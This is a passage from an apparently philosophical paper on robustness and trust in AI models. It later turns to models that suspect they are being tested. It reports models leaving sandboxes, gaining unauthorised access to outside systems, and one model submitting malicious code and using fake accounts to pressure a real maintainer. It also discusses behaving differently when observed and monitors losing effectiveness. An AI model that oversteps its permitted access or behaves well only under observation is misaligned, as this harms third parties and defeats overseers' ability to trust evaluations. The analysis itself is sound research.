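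But safety requires less than robustness. On the version Srinivasan finds more plausible, safety rules out only false beliefs in similar cases. A program that checks whether customers are at least 18 should change its answer on their 18th birthday. If it always does so correctly, it is never wrong in similar cases. Yet its answer for a customer who turns 18 today is not robust, because a customer one day younger gets a different answer. It would be odd to call the program untrustworthy for that reason.

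Hornischer lets "relevantly similar" depend on context, so we could decide that customers on either side of their eighteenth birthday are not relevantly similar. But we would then have to know where the program should switch before we could say what robustness means.

### Four principles

The main theorem leaves □ undefined, apart from a few logical rules such as the step from □(φ ∧ ψ) to □φ and □ψ, and does not require a chain of inputs or a fixed distance. It also assumes four principles, in which "Somewhere" means "on at least one input, similar or not".

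| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it. |
| Robustness | φ → □φ, for φ in T | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly. |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → Somewhere □¬φ, for φ in T | If the model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly does not show it. |
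| Moore-closure | If φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to tricks that would produce it. |

Countermodels is plausible for labels. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 may be one small change away from being labelled 7, but a clearly written 2 should not be.

In Moore-closure, the formula φ ∨ □¬φ means that either the model already shows φ or no small change can make it show φ. Hornischer argues that if we trust the model's label of 7, we should also be able to trust that nobody can easily trick it into giving that label. The name "Moore-closure" comes from "Moore sentences" such as "it is raining, but I do not know it", which can be true even though I can never know them.

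The theorem states that the four principles together imply ◇φ ↔ □φ for every trustworthy behaviour φ. That is, if the model shows φ on one input similar to s, it shows φ on all of them. A trustworthy behaviour then has no boundary at which it stops, which is what Hornischer means by triviality.

### The derivation by Fitch's lemma

The proof adapts a paradox about knowledge that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch learned of it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified 60 years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Suppose a certain tree has an even number of leaves and nobody ever knows this. Nobody could know both of these facts together, because anyone who knew that the number is even would make it false that nobody ever knows this. So if every truth could be known by someone,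 every truth is in fact known by someone at some time.

Hornischer replaces "somebody knows" with "robustly" and "possibly" with "somewhere". Let φ be a trustworthy behaviour, such as labelling an image as a 7, and let ψ stand for φ ∨ □¬φ.

1. Suppose there is an input s on which a small change would trick the model into φ. Then ¬φ and ¬□¬φ are both true on s, so ψ is false there.
2. By Moore-closure, ψ is also trustworthy.
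3. We can therefore apply Countermodels to ψ. Since ψ is false on s, there is an input t on which it is robustly false, so □(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) is true on t.
4. It follows that □¬φ and □¬□¬φ are both true on t.
5. By Factivity, the second of these gives ¬□¬φ on t, which contradicts the first.
6. So there is no such input s. If the model shows φ on any input similar to a given one, it also shows φ on the given one, which we write ◇φ → φ.
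7. Robustness adds φ → □φ, so we have ◇φ → □φ. The converse follows from Factivity, which gives both □φ → φ and φ → ◇φ.

The proof is correct, but step 3 applies Countermodels to a case much less plausible than the clearly written 2. It requires an image t such that the model labels neither t nor any similar image as a 7, yet labels some image similar to t as a 7, which is impossible. We could therefore accept Countermodels for labels but not for ψ. Some philosophers respond to Fitch similarly, claiming only that we can know truths of certain simple kinds.

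That would block the main theorem but not the simpler one, which uses neither Countermodels nor Moore-closure. With a fixed distance, Robustness is enough for triviality. If the model shows φ on an image similar to s, it must show φ robustly there. Since s is similar to that image, the model also shows φ robustly on s. The other principles matter only for other notions of robustness.

Hornischer leaves □ undefined, so the main theorem also applies to explanations. Let □φ mean that we can explain why the model shows φ, and suppose that the model refuses someone a loan and we cannot explain the refusal. Nobody could explain that whole situation, because that would include explaining the refusal. Hornischer concludes that Countermodels probably fails for explainability.

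### A fixed margin, a shrinking margin, or a probability

Hornischer considers three definitions of robustness. The first uses the fixed distance ε, and if we count every robust behaviour as trustworthy, it satisfies all four principles and so leads to triviality. More exactly, a trustworthy behaviour must be the same for all inputs linked by a chain of small steps. This is harmless if the classes are far apart. If all realistic inputs lie from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 1, no chain crosses the gap, and the model can robustly label the upper group as 7s. Hornischer objects that in many tasks the classes do not separate so cleanly. Some scans with a tumour, for example, may look almost the same as scans without one.

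The second definition lets the distance vary with the input. □φ is true on s if there is some distance, however small, within which the model always shows φ. A model that labels everything above 0.6 as a 7 now shows this non-trivial behaviour robustly, because the input 0.61 has a margin of 0.01 and 0.601 has a margin of 0.001.

Countermodels is the principle that fails. At exactly 0.6, the model does not give the label 7, but an arbitrarily small change to the input can produce it, so ψ is false there. ψ is true at every other input, including 0.599, which has its own margin. So ψ is false at one input but is not robustly false at any. Losing Countermodels seems minor, since the examples never supported it for ψ.

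This definition makes robustness too easy to achieve. Suppose a neural network labels an image as a stop sign when it gives that label a probability above 0.9. Typical networks are continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the image changes the probability as little as we like. An image with a probability of 0.91 will therefore keep its label under small enough changes. Hornischer points out that every such network counts as robust in recognising stop signs, regardless of its training. Even a network that a sticker can fool counts as robust. Requiring a minimum margin would bring back the fixed distance. Hornischer suggests looking for a measure of similarity closer to human perception.

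Under the third definition, □φ is true on s if an input drawn at random from around s has a probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.7, of showing φ. Inputs closer to s are usually more likely to be drawn. Factivity can then fail, because s itself may not show φ even if most inputs near it do. Hornischer therefore proves the main theorem from a weaker form of Factivity, which this definition satisfies under plausible conditions.

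Here too, avoiding triviality means giving up Countermodels. Hornischer's example has only two inputs, a and b. The model shows behaviour p only on a, and the threshold is 2/3.

| Drawing from around | Chance of a, where the model shows p | Chance of b, where it does not | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | p is robust |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither p nor ¬p is robust |

The model shows p robustly wherever it shows p at all, and p is not trivial, because the result at b is undecided. But the model does not show p on b, and there is no input on which it robustly does not show p. Countermodels therefore fails for p itself. In the image example, this would mean that no image is clearly not a 7. More is lost here than with the shrinking margin.

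Hornischer finds the probabilistic definition promising because it lies between the other two. It can avoid triviality, and it does not make every classifier robust, since an image near a boundary has many neighbours on the other side. For the same reason, an ordinary cut-off can still violate Robustness. Suppose we draw evenly from the inputs within 0.1 of a given input, and the model labels everything above 0.6 as a 7. Around 0.62, only 60% of the inputs get that label, which is below the threshold of 70%. The label is robust only above 0.64. The stretch where it is not robust has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.04, but any exception violates the principle.

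It may be more useful to allow exceptions to robustness and count them. Hornischer asks whether a quantitative notion of robustness would give positive results. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then for 80% of them, no change smaller than 0.1 alters this model's label. A tester could compare such a figure with a required minimum, as TPTND compares frequencies. Robustness would then be close to reliability under small changes.

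### Replies from engineers and logicians

Apparently no one has published a reply to Hornischer yet, but the engineers Leino and colleagues had already found a way around the simpler theorem by letting the classifier abstain near a boundary. They call a classifier globally robust if it never gives different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, not counting abstentions. They calculate how fast each label's score can change as the image changes, and the classifier abstains if another label could overtake the leading one within the margin ε. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network labelled 63% of the images correctly with a guaranteed margin of 1.58.

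On the line from 0 to 1, such a classifier might label inputs above 0.65 as 7s and inputs below 0.55 as 1s, and abstain in between. It satisfies φ → □(φ or abstain) instead of φ → □φ. This breaks the chain, because one step from a 7 may lead to an abstention, and the guarantee does not cover the neighbours of an abstention.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires a label to stay the same under small input changes only if the network's confidence in it exceeds a certain level, and calculates the lowest level at which the network meets this requirement. A doctor might accept either guarantee, since she can examine borderline scans herself. But *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds that engineers have no agreed definition of global robustness.

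Hornischer also asks whether philosophers' solutions to Fitch's paradox could help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether the proof of the paradox goes wrong. One proposal is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "not not p" to p. This proposal has little appeal for a digit classifier, because we can check whether it labels an image as a 7.

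*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) uses a weak modal logic in which "for every p" covers only a selected set of propositions. Hornischer's T already restricts the principles to a selected set, and Moore-closure puts the troublesome sentence ψ into that set. Applying the paper's solution to robustness would therefore probably mean rejecting Moore-closure.

### Paraphrases and sampled answers

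For a language model, the input s is a prompt, and a behaviour might be continuing "The sun is" with "shining". Hornischer suggests counting two prompts as similar if they are synonymous. If that means having exactly the same meaning, the fixed-margin theorem is harmless, because it only requires the model to behave the same way within each separate cluster of prompts that share a meaning. The theorem is also harmless for a loan program if two applicants count as similar when they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. A robust approval is then one that would not change if the applicant's gender did.

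The theorem becomes a problem when small differences add up. A user might ask whether it is safe to take two tablets, a couple of tablets, a few tablets, several tablets or a lot of tablets. Each wording is close to the one before. If the model answers "yes" to the first question and no small change of wording may change its answer, it will also answer "yes" to the last. To be safe, it has to change its answer between two similar wordings.

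Hornischer also applies the probabilistic definition to a language model's random choice of words. A state is a prompt together with one answer, and □φ is true if answers to that prompt show φ with a probability above τ. If a model asked for a fact about Paris mentions the city, we want to know that this was not an accident. If τ is 0.7, a model that answers "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1 gives only "Canberra" robustly.

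In this setting, Robustness alone implies triviality. If at least one possible answer to a prompt shows φ, then φ must have a probability above τ for that prompt. If no possible answer shows φ, its probability is zero. So φ is never undecided, which is all that triviality means here. This result is acceptable, since we want a model to be almost certain to mention Canberra when asked about Australia's capital and never to mention it when asked for a recipe.

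Satisfying Robustness at all is the hard part. If the model mentions Canberra in one recipe out of a million, that answer shows the behaviour but not robustly, so mentioning Canberra is not trustworthy for any prompt. Some sampling methods discard the least likely words at each step, which removes many such accidents but cannot be expected to remove them all. A tester who saw no mention of Canberra in 1,000 recipes could not rule out such accidents.

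## Language models that suspect they are being tested

We can use a frequency test to learn about a system in use only if the test runs are a fair sample of how it behaves in use. We can usually assume this for a die, which behaves the same when a tester throws it. But a language model responds to text, and the text of a test often shows that it is a test, for example by describing an implausible company. Recent models often mention that they may be in a test in the reasoning they write before acting. In this section, a model "suspects" a test if its written reasoning or internal activity represents the situation as a possible test. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs, though Pritchard denies that they do.

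### The sandbox results as a judgement

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a model can act without affecting anything outside it. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, after testing how often it would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

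If each model faced the same scenarios once, there must have been at least 359 scenarios, because no smaller number gives both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359, Mythos 5.2 would have gone outside in 11 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 12. The Wilson interval for 11 in 359 runs from about 1.7% to 5.4%. The test therefore gives no reason to rank Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5, but chance cannot explain the difference from Mythos 5.

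To write the result in TPTND, let m be Mythos 5.2 and let "outside" be the output in question. The model ought never to produce it, so the reference is 0. Suppose a company that wants to use the model will tolerate a rate of 5%. The premises of the rule IT are then

Γ ⊢ x : outside (0)

Δ ⊢ mₙ : outside (0.031)

|0 − 0.031| ≤ 0.05

and the conclusion is

Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(mₙ : outside (0.031)).

Mythos 5 gets UTrust because its gap is 0.39. A more careful company would want the whole interval to be below 5%, and 359 scenarios would not quite be enough for that.

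### The step to behaviour in use

Let xₜₑₛₜ describe the model under test and xᵤₛₑ the same model at work. From the verdict Trust, the rule ET gives us the range

xₜₑₛₜ : outside [0, 0.05]

while the company wants to know

xᵤₛₑ : outside [0, 0.05].

TPTND has no rule for inferring the second from the first, so the company has to add a premise that the two variables have the same probability. That premise may be false if the model's behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test.

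A longer test would eventually expose the die that turns to sixes after six throws, but it may not expose a model that reacts to testing, because every additional run is another test. Kubyshkina and Primiero's knowledge operator has the same limit, since it requires Trust to persist through all later tests but places no condition on behaviour in use.

We can say how large the error might be. Let q be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, p₁ its probability of going outside in those runs, and p₀ its probability in the others. The overall rate is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between testing and use, then

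rate in use − rate in test = (qₜₑₛₜ − qᵤₛₑ) × (p₀ − p₁).

The error is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour.

The first factor could be large. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended. This was a different test from the sandbox, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test as often in its everyday work would behave much the same in both settings.

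Suppose, for illustration, that the model suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios but suspects one in only 10% of its ordinary work. Very different models could then have produced the 3.1% figure.

| Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it does not | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 30% | 3.1% | 27% |
| 3.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

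All three models have the same record, so they all get the verdict Trust. When they suspect a test, the model in the second row behaves better and the one in the third row behaves worse, perhaps because it treats the people in a test as imaginary.

Anthropic could look separately at the scenarios in which the model showed no suspicion, but there were only about 14 of these (4% of 359). Even if the model had stayed inside the sandbox in all 14, its true rate of leaving the sandbox when it suspects nothing could still be as high as 19%.

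Testing and use also differ in ways unrelated to suspicion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A test without those safeguards is therefore not quite a test of the product most customers use. Some work lasts much longer than a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic had found long tasks on networked computers hard to test in a short time.

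### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

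Nine in 43 is 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. One might discount this figure because the model may have taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. If so, its conduct may be poor evidence of how it treats people it believes are real, just as a player's conduct in a war game is poor evidence of how he treats his neighbours.

AISI tested this excuse by replaying the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall in a variation where they told the model that the target was a real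 person with no connection to the exercise.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's view of whether a situation is real can make little difference to its actions. But a model may not accept what testers tell it, and an assurance that somebody is real could even look like part of a test. The model acknowledged the harm when questioned separately, which partly addresses this worry, but its answers need not match whatever guided it while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

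In four earlier incidents, the models' behaviour was easier to excuse. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further cases in about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

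Most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate of misconduct. The incidents do show that "test" and "use" can overlap, because the models' actions had real effects during what both they and their testers treated as an exercise.

### Signs that suspicion does matter

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from the models' internal activity. For Mythos 5.2's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in test conversations. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)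 reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

If the score is taken at face value, suspicion shaped some choice in more than two in five conversations. But the score doesn't show whether suspicion made the choice better or worse, or by how much. Adding a sentence about the artificial setting and refusing to steal a password could both count. cheema complains that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, which together make up the second factor in the formula, p₀ − p₁.

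The sandbox figures are weak evidence that the factor is modest. Mythos 5.2 scored seven percentage points higher than Opus 5.5 for evaluation awareness, but the two did almost equally well in the sandbox. The awareness scores come from different tests, however, and comparing two models cannot separate the effect of suspicion from the effects of their other differences.

The same difficulty affects AISI's replays, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and mentioned a test more often. Either better training or greater suspicion could explain the drop in attacks, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about which does, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because both training and suspicion changed from one model to the next.

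An experiment could settle this if it kept the model and the task the same and varied only the suspicion, either by making the scenario more realistic or by suppressing the model's internal representation of a test. It would also have to be large. If suspicion halved the rate of going outside, from 6% to 3%, testers would need about 750 runs with suspicion and 750 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sorting existing records by whether the model mentioned a test would be easier but less convincing, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in how strongly they encourage going outside.

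For now, Mythos 5's record is evidence against the hopeful idea that models misbehave only when they think no real people are involved. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 would behave as well unobserved as it did in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In November the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", meaning that people reach them by judgement and not by a rule.

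### Sampling use directly

A developer can avoid some of these problems by recording what a model does in ordinary use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and that the model took these actions to further the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. This rate can't be compared with the 3.1%, because the sandbox scenarios were built to give the model an opportunity to act badly, which most ordinary requests don't. One bad action in 10,000 requests could still be one in 30 of the requests where a bad action was possible.

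Monitoring also catches only what the monitor can recognise. The monitor is now often a language model that reviews another model's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Every action the monitor misses makes the observed frequency too low.

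### Unreliable, or reliable and untrustworthy?

Suppose experiments eventually found a model like the one in the table's second row, which goes outside in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. ISO and IEC define reliability relative to given conditions, so this model is fairly reliable under test and unreliable in ordinary work. A company that wants to use it for ordinary work can simply call it unreliable.

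The case is harder if a company monitors the model at every moment and tells it so. The model then behaves well at work too, so it is reliable under the conditions in which the company uses it. Someone who bases trustworthiness on motives can still deny that the model is trustworthy. Ryan's sexist employer, who fears legal sanctions, would not become trustworthy if the inspectors moved into his office permanently. The company would be relying on its monitoring, as Baier's shoppers rely on the security guards.

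Ryan could not say this of the model, because he denies that AI has motives. For him, the model is reliable only when watched. Someone who counts any internal state that steers behaviour as a motive might be able to say it, but would need to know why the model behaves better under observation. The model might pursue good test results as a goal, or training might have given it careful habits that test-like text happens to trigger. The first case is much closer to that of the employer than the second, and both could produce the same frequencies.

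Internal evidence could help distinguish them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, ignorance of the limits does not explain the behaviour, although under the normative account we would still have to ask whether we can fairly blame the model.

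Motives also matter when the excuse is that a situation seemed unreal. An actor who stabs a colleague with what he reasonably believes is a stage knife shows no ill will. The models in the four misconfigured tests were closer to this actor than Mythos 5 was, because their instructions had described a simulation. Mythos 5 came up with its own poor reasons for thinking the situation was unreal. A person of good will who was unsure whether a stranger was real would err on the side of not harming them.

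Simion and Kelp's account, which is based on functions, can be applied without settling any of this. If an agent's function is to carry out tasks within the limits that people set, its trustworthiness depends on whether it is disposed to do so in normal conditions, presumably those of ordinary work. The model in the second row is not trustworthy on this account, because it responds to signs of a test instead of the limits themselves, much as the tumour classifier responds to the hospital's name. Constant monitoring would improve the model's behaviour without changing what it responds to.

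The difficulty is again what the model was selected for. Developers train models in test-like settings and release versions that pass their tests, so passing tests partly explains why a given model exists. If that gives the model the function of passing tests, it fulfils that function even if it behaves well only under test. Anthropic's stated design is different. In its constitution for Claude, which Cheema quotes, it asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". But for Simion and Kelp, history takes precedence over design. To call the model untrustworthy, they would have to appeal to the history of AI agents as a type, and argue that people keep using such agents for the work they do when nobody is testing them.
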